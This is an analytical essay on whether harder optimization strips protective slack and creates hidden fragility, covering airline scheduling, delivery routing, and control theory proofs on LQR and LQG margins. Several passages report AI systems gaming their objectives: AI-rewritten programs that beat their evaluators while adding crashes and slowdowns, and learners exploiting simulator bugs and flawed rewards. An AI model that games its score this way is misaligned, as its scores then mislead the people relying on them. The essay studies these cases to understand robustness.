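# Whether harder optimization of AI objectives removes protective slack and creates fragility

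## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Optimization is the search for the design, plan or setting that scores best on some chosen quantity. Engineers use it to tune aircraft controls and schedule fleets, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to train their models. An old worry is that this search removes spare capacity, idle time and unused options because they lower the score in ordinary conditions, and that the system then fails more easily in unusual ones. A related worry is about designers tolerating less variation in what a system does.

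Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics*, make almost exactly this claim. They write that optimization often eliminates redundancy and tends to eliminate heterogeneity, and that many transport and production systems are most efficient close to the point where they break down. In road traffic, for example, flow at maximum capacity sooner or later collapses, so the road carries less during rush hour, when drivers need it most. They see nothing wrong with optimization in principle, but object to how people usually apply it. This leaves open whether the harm comes from optimizing harder or from leaving things out of the objective.

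### An aircraft with no spare minutes

Baty and Parmentier (2026), in *Managing delay in tail assignment*, studied how Air France decides which individual aircraft will fly which flights over the coming week. Aircraft of the same type can burn different amounts of fuel, so the airline saves money by working the economical ones hard, and that means short stops between flights. For two consecutive flights by one aircraft, the slack $\omega$ is

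$$\omega = T^{\text{dep}}_{\text{next}} - T^{\text{arr}}_{\text{previous}} - \Delta,$$

where the two $T$s are scheduled times and $\Delta$ is the time the crew needs to turn the aircraft round. If the aircraft arrives $\xi$ minutes late, the next flight inherits a delay of $\max(\xi - \omega,\, 0)$.

Suppose an aircraft is due to land at 10:00, needs 50 minutes on the ground, and is next due to depart at 11:10. It has 20 minutes of slack. If it lands 15 minutes late, the next flight can still leave on time. If it lands 30 minutes late, the next flight leaves 10 minutes late. If a planner moves the departure to 10:50, there is no slack, and landing 30 minutes late delays the next flight by the full 30 minutes. If the later stops are just as tight, the aircraft's remaining flights that day are also 30 minutes late.

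The *objective* is the quantity the planner tries to minimize or maximize, in this example the operating cost, which is mainly fuel. *Nominal conditions* are those the planner optimized for, here every flight being on time. *Slack* is capacity, distance from a limit or unused options that the objective does not reward under those conditions. *Margin* is the largest disturbance a system can take without failing, here 20 minutes of lateness for the connection. Slack and margin are both 20 minutes in this case, but they are different things. A spare aircraft engine in a hangar is also slack, but it gives no margin against a late landing.

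*Robustness* means keeping acceptable performance under a stated set of disturbances, and *fragility* means a large loss of performance from a small change of a stated kind. The tight schedule also has *hidden fragility*, which is fragility that the nominal score does not reveal, because the score shows only that the 10:50 departure is cheaper.

The word "stated" in those definitions matters because calling a plan fragile means very little without naming the disturbance. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) defines robustness by specifying the system, the property, the disturbances, and how little the property must change under them. Fragility has to be specified in the same way. The paper also counts efficiency as robustness to scarce resources. On that reading, the tight schedule is the more robust plan if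 fuel runs short and the more fragile one if fog delays the morning arrivals. Recovery after a failure is a separate matter. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI safety, reserves "resilience" for recovery from a shock and "antifragility" for improvement because of one.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that harder optimization creates fragility rests on four premises.

1. Designers score the objective under nominal conditions.
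2. Some features that protect the system cost score under those conditions.
3. Stronger optimization finds those features and removes them.
4. Conditions outside the nominal range occur in use.

*Optimization strength* here means how far a search or training process moves a system from its starting point toward the best score. If all four premises hold, the margin shrinks as the score rises, and people watching only the score won't notice the margin shrinking.

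A recent software experiment involves all of them. In *AIchilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined programs that AI agents had rewritten to run computer systems better. In this process, an agent proposes a new version of a human-written program, an evaluator scores it on a fixed set of workloads, and the best versions go forward to the next round. The researchers tested 30 such programs, searching for valid workloads on which the new version did worse than the human original. They found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory use, 7 crashes or invalid results, and 6 cases of plainly worse solutions.

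The first premise is the easiest to check, since anyone can read the evaluator and see what it scores. Prism, one of the human-written originals, decides which graphics processor should host which language model. Its evaluator rewards balanced memory pressure on a set of test cases. The original makes a single pass and has 45 lines of code. One AI-written replacement has 456 lines, tries many orderings and swaps, and scores higher, but its running time grows much faster as processors are added. In a live cluster, the delay can leave models placed according to outdated demand.

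Proofs and comparisons between designs with different amounts of protection both bear on the second premise. QuantEcon's economics lecture *Robustness* compares two decision rules and finds that the less robust one does better when the model is nearly right but loses more as the model's error grows. *Service Time Window Design in Last-Mile Delivery* (2025) describes the same pattern, which it calls "tortoise versus hare," in delivery routes. The route that allows tighter and more reliable delivery windows can take somewhat longer to drive.

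Zhou and colleagues also provide evidence on the second premise, and it is mixed. When they penalized every candidate program that showed a weakness, Prism's 19% improvement over the human version fell to nothing, and a 49% improvement in scheduling database transactions fell to 3.9%. Much of the gain had apparently come from giving up protection. But on a third task, spreading load across copies of a model's components, the penalized search scored higher (0.153) than both the unpenalized search (0.141) and the human program (0.126). One pair of scores could be luck, but the second premise plainly does not always hold.

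Testing the third premise requires experiments that hold the objective fixed and vary the optimization strength. A before-and-after comparison like this one has only two points, so it is suggestive at best. Zhou and colleagues report that a rewriting framework that stayed closer to the human code produced fewer kinds of weakness than one that rewrote whole programs, which fits the premise. They also added a warning about the four types of weakness to the AI's instructions, but the weaknesses came back.

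Evidence for the fourth premise has to come from records of deployed systems. One rewritten program crashed on a valid input, a workload with 8 components and 288 copies. A deliberate search for bad inputs can show that such cases exist, but not how often an operator will meet one.

### The rival hypothesis

One reply is that if the objective includes the disturbances, protection raises the score, and a stronger optimizer should build more of it.

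The Air France work is good evidence for the reply. Baty and Parmentier compared plans that minimize operating cost alone with plans that minimize operating cost plus the expected cost of delays, using 129 past planning problems from the airline. They calculated the cost of every plan under 100 delay scenarios. Because the objective now included delay costs, their best method added slack to the plans. This raised operating cost by 21% on average, but cut delay cost by 79% and total cost by 62%.

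They also ran a weaker search method on the same objective, which is a more relevant comparison for this question. With 100 scenarios, the stronger optimizer's operating cost was 16% higher than the weaker one's, but its delay cost was 64% lower and its total cost was 49% lower. The stronger optimizer therefore spent more on protection and got more of it, the opposite of what the third premise would suggest.

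The saving is overstated. Airlines already pad their schedules by overstating the turn time $\Delta$, but the cost-only plan in the comparison had no such padding, which made its delay costs unrealistically high. Baty and Parmentier report, however, that padding often makes it impossible to cover every flight with the available fleet. *A concise guide to existing and emerging vehicle routing problem variants* (2019) also describes adding slack to a plan that ignores uncertainty as natural but not cost-effective. Planners who add slack by rule of thumb tend to put it in the wrong places, while an optimizer that has a description of the disturbances can put it where it is needed.

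The reply cannot cover a disturbance that nobody wrote down. The Air France plans guard against delays like those in the scenarios. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) contrasts Carlson and Doyle's theory of highly optimized tolerance with other accounts of complexity. The theory's central feature is that optimized systems are robust to expected disturbances but fragile to unexpected ones. The two hypotheses therefore disagree more about how complete an objective can be than about optimization.

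### Two routes to failure

An optimized system can fail because its designers had a wrong model of the world, even if their objective was right, or because it successfully optimized a wrong objective.

Delivery planning shows what can happen when an optimizer uses the wrong model. In *Vehicle Routing with Time-Dependent Travel Times*, Blauth, Held and colleagues (2022) planned 35,000 deliveries in ten cities, using real speed data and minimizing a cost of $200 per vehicle plus $20 per working hour. Many customers had a one-hour delivery window. The plan that modelled how traffic changes over the day made no late deliveries. The plan that assumed every trip takes its average time cost 0.1% less, but 1,656 deliveries were late, the worst by nearly 13 minutes. The plan that assumed the worst travel time of the day made no late deliveries but cost 7.7% more.

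That last result favours the rival hypothesis, but zero late deliveries is a nominal score. Blauth and colleagues scored all the plans on the same hourly speeds that the best plan had used, and those speeds were averages over several Mondays. They evidently saw the problem, because they then added small penalties, from $1 to $4, for arriving in the last 15 minutes of a window, which made the optimizer more likely to leave some time to spare.

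On the second route, the system predicts correctly and does what its score rewards, but the score leaves out something people want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that more reliable optimization can then reinforce the defect, but it also gives a limit. Let $G_S(\pi)$ be the score that a policy $\pi$ receives and $G_H(\pi)$ its value by the intended standard. If the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for *every* available policy, then the policy with the best score falls short of the truly best policy by at most $2\varepsilon$. No amount of optimization can do more damage under that condition, because the score can overstate the chosen policy's value and understate the best policy's, each by at most $\varepsilon$.

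The word "every" is the problem, because designers usually know only that the error is small on the cases they tested, and optimization moves the system toward untested cases. The same algebra applies to a wrong model if $G_S$ is the performance the model predicts.

In AI the two routes often overlap. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which learning systems exploited bugs in a physics simulator, blind spots in a learned model of an environment, and flaws in the reward itself. A simulator bug is an error in the model and a flawed reward is an error in the objective, but both can give a high score to behaviour nobody wanted. The distinction still matters because better data about the world will repair a wrong model but not a wrong objective.

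### Controllers and trained models

Much of the mathematics on this question comes from control theory, and much of the current concern is about AI, so both need a brief explanation.

A *controller* is a device or program that reads measurements of a system and uses them to choose how to adjust it. A thermostat, for example, reads the room temperature and switches the heating on or off. This creates *feedback*, a loop in which the result of one action shapes the next. Feedback lets engineers get accurate behaviour from crude parts, since a controller with a good sensor can keep correcting a powerful but imprecise motor. Alderson and Doyle regard automated control as the main source of "robust yet fragile" behaviour in complex systems, because a loop that protects a system in normal operation can do extreme damage when it fails or somebody hijacks it.

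A *trained model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, often billions of them. A training process adjusts these numbers step by step to improve a score on examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries actions and receives a reward as its score, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. The reward is usually a *proxy*, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designers want.

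The two fields share a foundation. *At least it's an ethos?* (Recht, 2026) traces reinforcement learning to optimal control, the branch of control theory that chooses actions by minimizing a cost, and warns that a designer who asks only for minimum cost will get "cheap, fragile garbage". The designer has to put everything that matters into the cost, the constraints or the method of solution. Even then, the design may lack protection. Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* showed that a standard controller has no guaranteed margin even though it accounts for random noise.

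### Two meanings of tolerated variance

"Tolerating less variation" can refer to two aims that can conflict. A designer may suppress variation in behaviour, so that the system does the same thing every time, or limit the spread of losses, so that bad days are not much worse than ordinary ones.

Keeping one part of a system steady can require another part to vary. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature by varying the heating. If the heater's output were fixed, the room would get cold on the first cold night. Helbing and Balietti make a related point about heterogeneity, that a system whose parts all behave alike has fewer ways to adapt.

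Limiting the spread of losses tends to add slack. In the Air France model, each additional minute of delay costs more as the delay grows, because long delays cause missed connections and compensation claims. An optimizer minimizing that cost will accept several short delays to avoid one long one, and pay for spare minutes on the connections where a long delay could start.

The difference is just as large for a trained model. A developer can train a language model to answer a question in nearly the same way each time, but on an unfamiliar question it may then give the same wrong answer each time. Training it to do tolerably well on its worst inputs is a different task, and may require more variety in its behaviour.

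## Proofs about how sensitive optimal controllers are

For a few simple kinds of system, the best controller has an exact formula, so it is possible to change the system slightly and calculate whether the controller still works. Control theorists can therefore prove things about optimization and margins that researchers in other fields can only test by experiment. The best-known results concern two controllers that minimize the same kind of cost function. One has a large guaranteed margin and the other has none, and they differ only in how much of the system they measure.

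### The regulator and its guarantee

The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) works on a system whose condition at any moment is a short list of numbers $x$, the *state*. For a train these might be position and speed. The control input $u$, such as motor force, changes the state according to

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu,$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of $x$, and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. The designer wants to hold $x$ at zero and chooses two weights, $Q$ and $R$. The regulator is the feedback rule $u = -Kx$ that minimizes

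$$J = \int_0^\infty \left( x^\top Q x + u^\top R u \right) dt.$$

The first term charges for deviations and the second for control effort, so a larger $Q$ means weighting performance more heavily against effort.

Engineers usually describe a controller's tolerance with two numbers. The *gain margin* is the range of factors $m$ by which the actuator's real strength can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable, meaning that small deviations grow instead of dying away. The *phase margin* is the extra lag the loop can take before it becomes unstable, measured as an angle, with 360 degrees for one full cycle of an oscillation. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes military specifications that require both margins for piloted aircraft. The margins have to cover modelling errors, manufacturing tolerances, wear and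 mistakes in maintenance.

A system with one state variable shows how minimizing the cost gives the regulator a margin that the designer didn't ask for. In the system $\dot{x} = x + u$, any deviation grows if nobody controls it. The rule $u = -kx$ makes deviations shrink whenever $k$ is greater than 1. If the cost is $\int (qx^2 + u^2)\,dt$, the best value is $k = 1 + \sqrt{1+q}$. Even when $q$ is almost zero, so that the designer cares about little except saving effort, the best $k$ is still about 2, which is about twice what stability requires. The actuator can therefore lose half its strength before the system becomes unstable, and extra strength never makes it unstable.

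The general result follows from an inequality that Kalman proved for regulators with one input. Let $L(j\omega)$ be the loop's response to a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, written as a complex number that gives the size and lag of the wave that comes back round. For every LQR,

$$|1 + L(j\omega)| \ge 1 \quad \text{at every frequency.}$$

The loop reaches the edge of instability when a change moves $L$ to $-1$, because the returning wave then sustains itself. The inequality keeps $L$ at least a distance of 1 from that point. Multiplying the actuator's strength by $m$ moves $L$ to $-1$ only if $L$ was at $-1/m$, and $L$ cannot be there for any $m$ above one half, because $-1/m$ is then less than 1 away from $-1$. A pure lag rotates $L$ without changing its size, so it can move $L$ to $-1$ only if $L$ has size 1. Any such $L$ is at least 60 degrees around the circle from $-1$, because it must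 be at least 1 away. The regulator therefore remains stable if the actuator's strength is multiplied by any factor above one half, or if the lag increases by less than 60 degrees.

MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a lecture handout, states the guarantee for positive weights and a cost with no terms that multiply $x$ by $u$. Lehtomaki and colleagues add that, with several actuators, $R$ must also penalize each actuator separately, and they construct a regulator that violates this condition and has an arbitrarily small gain margin. The guarantee can be insufficient even when all these conditions hold. Their paper mentions a study for the Trident submarine's depth controller in which the loop became unstable when one of two actuators reached its limit. The guarantee does not cover this case because it only covers reductions down to half strength.

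It also assumes that the controller acts continuously, whereas a computer acts in steps. If an uncorrected deviation grows tenfold between steps and the objective barely penalizes control effort, the optimal controller cancels the whole deviation in one step. If the actuator is actually $m$ times as strong as modeled, each deviation is $10(1-m)$ times the last, so deviations shrink only if $m$ is between 0.9 and 1.1. Faster sampling widens this range, but no single range holds for every system.

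When its conditions hold, the regulator is evidence for the rival hypothesis that optimization can build protection. In a magnetic levitation example, the MIT handout compares controllers with similar peak control effort. A regulator with its gains tripled has a phase margin of slightly more than 80 degrees, while a conventional controller that reacts to the error and its rate of change has less than 30. But tripling the gains moved the regulator away from the optimum, so optimality doesn't account for the whole difference.

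### Doyle's example

Few controllers can measure the full state. In the MIT course's experiments, the levitation rig measures two of three state variables and a propeller arm measures only one, all with some noise. The usual solution is a *Kalman filter*, which runs a copy of the model alongside the real system. The filter predicts each measurement, then corrects its estimate of the state by a fixed proportion of the prediction error. If the model and the noise statistics are right, no other estimator has a smaller average squared error. An *LQG controller* (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) applies the regulator's rule to the filter's estimate, and it has the lowest expected cost of any controller with the same measurements.

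In 1978 John Doyle, then working for the manufacturer Honeywell, published a note titled *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, whose entire abstract reads "There are none." The proof is one example with two state variables:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Here $w$ is a random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$, $y$ is the only measurement, and $v$ is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost charges $q(x_1+x_2)^2$ for deviations and $u^2$ for effort. The optimal rule multiplies the estimate of $x_1 + x_2$ by $-f$, and the optimal filter corrects both estimates by $d$ times the difference between real and predicted measurement, where

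$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Now let the actuator's real strength be $m$, while the filter's model still has it as 1. The stability of the loop depends on a polynomial of degree four, all of whose coefficients must be positive. Two of them contain $m$, and they give

$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

As $q$ and $\sigma$ approach zero, $d$ and $f$ both approach 4, and $m$ must lie between 0.875 and 1.0625 for the system to be stable. When $q = \sigma = 60$, $d$ and $f$ are both 10 and the stable range is 0.92 to 1.01, so an actuator 1% stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable. Larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ shrink the range toward zero width, which proves that no stability margin holds for all LQG controllers.

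These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so the real window can be narrower. The full stability test leaves the upper limits unchanged and raises the lower ones to about 0.924 and 0.930.

In this example, weighting performance more heavily widens the gain margin if the controller measures both state variables, although it narrows the margin if the controller has to estimate them. With both measured, the regulator alone is stable whenever $m$ exceeds $2/f$. This lower limit falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as $q$ rises from zero to 60, and there is no upper limit.

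Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the regulator's guarantee still holds after a filter is added if every change in the real system also appears in the filter's internal model, but normally nobody updates that model. When the actuator is stronger than it is in the model, each command makes the estimate slightly wrong, and the next command depends on that estimate. LQG accounts for random noise, but this error is not random, because the controller's own actions cause it.

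Doyle pointed out that control engineers had often recommended putting less weight on control effort and assuming larger disturbances as informal ways to make a design less sensitive, but both changes shrink the margins in his example. The example is unstable without control, but he wrote that stable systems could show the same problem.

### How much of the blame belongs to optimization

Sigurd Skogestad, a Norwegian chemical engineer, later wrote to Doyle about the example. Model predictive control, a newer form of LQG, was by then used almost everywhere, yet Skogestad saw little mention of the small margins. He asked whether the problem had disappeared because engineers who choose reasonable weights rarely run into it, and he recalculated the example to find out.

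Within Doyle's set-up, no choice of weights helps. Even the widest window, 0.875 to 1.0625, is in Skogestad's judgment totally unacceptable in practice. He then changed one assumption. In Doyle's noise model, the same disturbance hits both state variables at once. Skogestad made it enter only where the actuator does, which he considers more usual, and told the design formula that it was enormous. These are his results with $q = 1$:

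| Design | Range of stable gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, full state measured | 0.47 to infinity | 62° |
| LQG, Doyle's noise model, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9° |
| LQG, Doyle's noise model, $\sigma = 10^{12}$ | 0.90 to 1.0000002 | 18° |
| LQG, noise at the actuator, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.91 to 1.08 | 9° |
| LQG, noise at the actuator, $\sigma = 10^{6}$ | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51° |
| LQG, noise at the actuator, $\sigma = 10^{12}$ | 0.47 to 167 | 61° |

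With $\sigma = 10^{12}$, the controller tolerates either almost no increase in gain or a 167-fold increase, depending on the direction of the assumed noise. Changing the direction alone has little effect, as the fourth row shows, unless the designer also assumes a very large disturbance.

This result is hard to blame on optimization strength alone, because every controller in the table is the exact optimum for its stated problem. The controllers differ in the weights and the assumed noise, which the designer specifies. Raising $q$ changes the objective rather than optimizing the same one harder. The example also refutes one hope about the rival hypothesis, that including random disturbances in the cost will produce protection in general. LQG minimizes expected cost under noise, but it can still leave no margin against a slightly wrong actuator because the cost does not include that error.

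In Skogestad's example, the regulator tolerates less delay as $q$ increases, a weakness that isn't apparent from its famous guarantee. It can take a delay of about 0.27 seconds with $q = 1$, 0.045 seconds with $q = 1{,}000$, and 0.0016 seconds with $q = 1{,}000{,}000$. A faster controller goes through more of a cycle during any given delay, so a shorter delay produces 60 degrees of lag. Meanwhile, the gain margin keeps growing, so an engineer who checked only gain would conclude that pushing for performance had made this system safer. Lehtomaki and colleagues likewise warn that the guarantees are inadequate when feedback gains are excessively large, because the model may not predict lag reliably at high frequencies.

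Small LQG margins turn up outside textbooks. Lehtomaki and colleagues reproduce a published design with a phase margin below 10 degrees and remark that such controllers can look quite reasonable in time-domain simulations, which can hide their fragility. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) describes a similar problem at LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves with laser beams between suspended mirrors. MacMillan and McCuller calculated LQG controllers for one of the loops that keep the mirrors aligned, trying many weightings between steady mirrors and a long detection range. All of the resulting controllers had phase margins below 10 degrees, while engineers usually want at least 30. LIGO's optics and mechanics drift, so a controller like that could easily become unstable in use.

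MacMillan and McCuller used measured noise from the detector in their calculation, but they did not run the controllers on the detector itself. When they added a limit on the loop's peak amplification, a technique from H-infinity control, the optimizer produced controllers with acceptable margins. These controllers broadly resembled the ones LIGO's engineers had tuned by hand, so the engineers had evidently been protecting margins that the LQG objective left out.

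### Making the filter worse on purpose

Doyle's 1978 note ends by suggesting that engineers give up some of the filter's optimality by designing it for noise that does not exist. *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) turned this into a procedure, which engineers later named *loop transfer recovery*. The designer adds a fictitious disturbance at the actuator and steadily increases it. This makes the filter rely more on the measurements and less on the model's prediction of what the actuator did, so an error in the actuator's assumed strength does less harm. In the limit, the loop behaves as if the controller measured the full state. Skogestad's last two rows show this happening.

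Recovery worsens performance under nominal conditions, and the equations of Doyle's example can be used to calculate by how much. If the noise is as Doyle specified it, with $q = \sigma = 1$, the optimal controller has an average cost of about 400. The controller from the fifth row of the table, which is stable from 0.52 to 6.05, has an average cost of about 240,000, roughly 600 times as much, because its filter reacts so strongly to each measurement that it passes a great deal of sensor noise on to the actuator. A better sensor would reduce this penalty, but the example still clearly illustrates the second premise, that features which protect a system can lower its score under nominal conditions. It also shows why an optimizer working on the original cost would never choose this controller.

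Lecture slides from the University of Washington, *LQG/Loop Transfer Recovery (LTR)*, describe the method as "not a conventional optimal control problem", although it uses the LQG formulas throughout. The designer first decides how the loop should behave, then adjusts the noise and cost terms until the formulas produce that behavior. The designer therefore chooses the numbers in the noise model to set the margin, not to estimate actual noise. *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)* calls the method a heuristic remedy.

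The procedure doesn't always work. According to Lehtomaki and colleagues, full recovery requires a *minimum-phase* system, which excludes systems that have delays or first respond in the wrong direction. LIGO's loops have delays, so they don't meet this condition. Recovery may also protect against errors at the actuator or the sensor, but not both. Ursu and Toader show that controllers designed this way can also lose their robustness.

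Lehtomaki and colleagues still defend LQG as a good starting point for designers who expect to revise their first result several times, and note that some LQG controllers have better margins than the corresponding regulator with full measurements. Doyle's proof shows that LQG controllers as a class have no guaranteed margins, but not how common bad cases are. Doyle later came to think that guarantees were the wrong goal. Looking back on the controversy in *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) calls the regulator's guarantees "of no practical value". By then, control theorists had built model error into optimal design, so a designer could state how wrong the model might be and optimize against that error.

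### Controllers that fail when their own numbers change

That work led to a second dispute. A finished controller is a list of numbers, which engineers store in a computer or build into a circuit, and neither reproduces them perfectly. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal*, tested what happens when those numbers are slightly off. They took examples from the published literature, including controllers that their designers had optimized specifically for robustness to errors in the model of the system. In several cases, vanishingly small changes to the controller's coefficients made the loop unstable. The loops usually had very poor gain and phase margins as well. Keel and Bhattacharyya added that controllers designed by other methods might be sensitive too, so they did not present the problem as unique to optimization. (Changes to a neural network's weights are the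 closest equivalent in AI.)

The most alarming number was for a magnetic suspension controller, which apparently could tolerate a change in its coefficients of only about $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$ percent. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, found this figure misleading. The controller has 14 coefficients, ranging in size from about 1,500 to about $8 \times 10^{17}$. Keel and Bhattacharyya had treated them as the coordinates of a point, found the shortest move that made the loop unstable, and divided its length by the point's distance from zero. That move has a length of about 1,179, which is tiny compared with $8 \times 10^{17}$, but nearly all of it falls on the smallest coefficient, which it changes by 80%.

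Moreira and Basilio instead calculated how far all the coefficients could vary at once, each by up to the same percentage, without any combination causing instability. For the suspension controller, the limit was 6.58%. Their measure gave higher tolerances in every example they re-examined, though the increase was often much smaller than for the suspension controller. In one example, the tolerance rose from 1.16% to 4.34%.

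One controller stayed fragile under the new measure. Its designers had optimized only the upper gain margin, and the loop remained stable when the gain rose to 3.5 times its nominal value. But after a correction to the original arithmetic, a fall in gain of 0.35% made it unstable, and the coefficients could vary by only 0.14%. Moreira and Basilio explain that, for this system, the curve of $L$ has to loop around the point $-1$, which must stay between the curve's two crossings of the axis. Raising the upper margin shifts the curve to one side, which brings the other crossing closer to $-1$.

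They then minimized a different quantity, which amounts to keeping the whole curve as far from $-1$ as possible. The new controller was stable from 0.75 to 1.50 times the nominal gain and tolerated 14.2% variation in its coefficients. Keel and Bhattacharyya's comparison controller for the same system, designed without optimization, tolerated 11.2%. It did far better than the controller optimized for one side of the margin and somewhat worse than the one optimized for distance in every direction. Moreira and Basilio blame badly chosen criteria and weights, and they are clearly right about this example.

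Their reply is less reassuring for a designer who does not yet know which criterion is bad. The upper gain margin does measure robustness, and a designer who optimized it and checked nothing else would have been satisfied. But the improved controller has a phase margin of only 19 degrees, below the usual floor of 30, so it tolerates changes in the coefficients but not enough lag. Moreira and Basilio say that a practical design has to include other goals, such as rejecting noise and limiting the control signal.

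### From linear controllers to learned ones

In *At least it's an ethos?* (March 2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht used Doyle's example to question optimal control as a foundation for engineering. He calls the regulator's margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" because they vanish once the controller has to estimate the state. Recht grants that optimal control is useful scaffolding, since an engineer with several interacting loops would rather adjust two weight matrices than dozens of unrelated gains. But the method needs a well-specified system, and nobody can solve the optimization exactly when horizons are long and measurements are uncertain. He thinks real robustness comes from engineering expertise and from years of simulation and pilot programmes.

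Recht goes further than the proofs when he describes every optimal control problem of reasonable complexity, apart from the regulator, as inherently fragile to model errors. Doyle proved only that LQG has no guaranteed margins, and Skogestad's calculations include LQG controllers with excellent margins. Recht's point about expertise is better supported, because in each of the repairs above, somebody noticed what the objective had left out and added it.

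These results apply to machine learning most directly when a learner minimizes the same cost. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) uses a version of Doyle's example in which the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The optimal controller is stable only for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007, and its phase margin is 0.07 degrees. A reinforcement learning system that found this controller by trial and error, without building a model, would have the same margins, because they don't depend on how the controller was found. In this restricted setting, then, better training can reduce the margins by bringing the system closer to the fragile optimum.

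Fragile problems are also expensive to learn. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, studied learners that receive a fixed set of recorded trials and must produce a controller from them. They proved that, once there are enough trials, the expected cost above the optimum for nearby systems cannot in the worst case fall below

$$\frac{1}{4N}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(H\,F^{-1}\right),$$

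where $N$ is the number of trials, $H$ measures how sharply the cost rises when the controller is designed for slightly wrong parameters, and $F$ measures how much each trial reveals about those parameters. The bound covers every algorithm that turns such data into a stabilizing linear controller. In an example modelled on Doyle's, one number $\sigma$ sets both the charge for control effort and the measurement noise. As $\sigma$ shrinks, $H$ grows in proportion to $\sigma^{-3/2}$ while $F$ settles at a constant. Making $\sigma$ 100 times smaller therefore means that the learner needs about 1,000 times as much data to get equally close to the optimum. Cheaper control and a better sensor would seem to make the task easier, but here they make the optimum harder to learn.

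*Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (2019) examines a related problem in controllers that get their measurements from a trained perception system. The statistics of that system's errors depend on its training data. The paper compares a Kalman filter tuned to those statistics with a filter designed to be less sensitive to them. The Kalman filter did better when the errors in use resembled those in training, but worse when they differed substantially.

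The theorems concern linear systems with quadratic costs, and most assume that the designer reaches the exact optimum, so none of this is a proof about large trained models. A language model is not linear, its training stops well short of any optimum, and no one has a formula for its margins. Recht argues that engineers should still take the linear cases as a warning, because nonlinearity seldom makes control easier. That is a reasonable presumption, but the regulator's guaranteed gain margin of one-half to infinity is also a linear result, and nobody would assume that it carries over to a neural network. Doyle's two-variable counterexample is relevant to trained models, though, because it refutes the general claim that a system optimized under realistic noise must tolerate small errors in its model. Anyone who makes that claim about a trained model needs evidence from that model. Doyle gave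 LQG designers the same advice in 1978, telling them to test the margins of each specific design.

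## Proven trade-offs between performance and robustness in feedback systems

A designer can often repair an LQG controller that has poor margins by changing the noise model or limiting the loop's peak amplification. Other limits apply to every linear controller, whatever the design method. The American engineer Hendrik Bode described the best known of them in 1945, in work on feedback amplifiers. Under this limit, no controller can reduce a loop's net amplification of disturbances, added up over all frequencies, below a fixed total.

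### Bode's integral

Suppose a disturbance pushes on a system in a regular wave, as swell rocks a ship. Feedback multiplies the size of the resulting error by $|S|$, where

$$S(j\omega) = \frac{1}{1 + L(j\omega)}$$

is the *sensitivity function*, and $L(j\omega)$ is again the size and lag with which a wave of frequency $\omega$ comes back round the loop. Feedback suppresses the disturbance where $|S|$ is below 1 and amplifies it where $|S|$ is above 1.

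The same function measures the margin, because $1/|S|$ is the distance from $L$ to the critical point $-1$. The smallest distance is $1/M_s$, where the *peak sensitivity* $M_s$ is the largest value of $|S|$ at any frequency. A peak of $M_s$ guarantees a phase margin of at least $2\arcsin(1/(2M_s))$, which is 29 degrees when $M_s = 2$. The true phase margin can be larger, because extra lag may not move $L$ toward $-1$ by the shortest route.

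Bode's integral is

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i p_i .$$

Each $p_i$ is the growth rate of an unstable mode, a deviation that grows in proportion to $e^{p_i t}$ if uncontrolled. The total is zero if there are no unstable modes. Stein (2003), in an article based on a 1989 lecture called *Respect the Unstable*, compares the integral to the conservation laws of physics. He calls the conserved quantity "dirt" because a designer can move it from one frequency to another but cannot eliminate it.

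The equation holds for a linear loop that has one input and one output, doesn't change over time, and is stable once the controller is connected. $L$ must also shrink faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies, which it does in real systems because motors and sensors can't follow very fast signals. Lavretsky and Wise extend the result to several inputs and outputs in *Bode's Integral Theorem and Flight Control*.

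The condition on $L$ explains why the linear-quadratic regulator appears to avoid this trade-off. Kalman's inequality, $|1+L| \ge 1$, means that the regulator does not amplify disturbances at any frequency, even when it stabilizes an unstable system. This is possible only because the theory assumes an actuator with no lag, so that $L$ shrinks no faster than $1/\omega$. With a realistic actuator, Bode's integral applies and $|S|$ must exceed 1 at some frequency.

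Suppose a controller for a stable system cuts errors tenfold at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second (about one cycle every six seconds). This contributes $\ln 0.1 = -2.3$ to the integral, so higher frequencies must contribute $+2.3$. If the controller spreads this evenly between 1 and 10 radians per second, it amplifies disturbances there by a factor of 1.3. If it has only the range from 1 to 3, the factor is 3.2. If the system is instead unstable with $p = 1$, stabilizing it adds $\pi$ to the total even if the controller suppresses no disturbances, and the two factors rise to 1.8 and 15.

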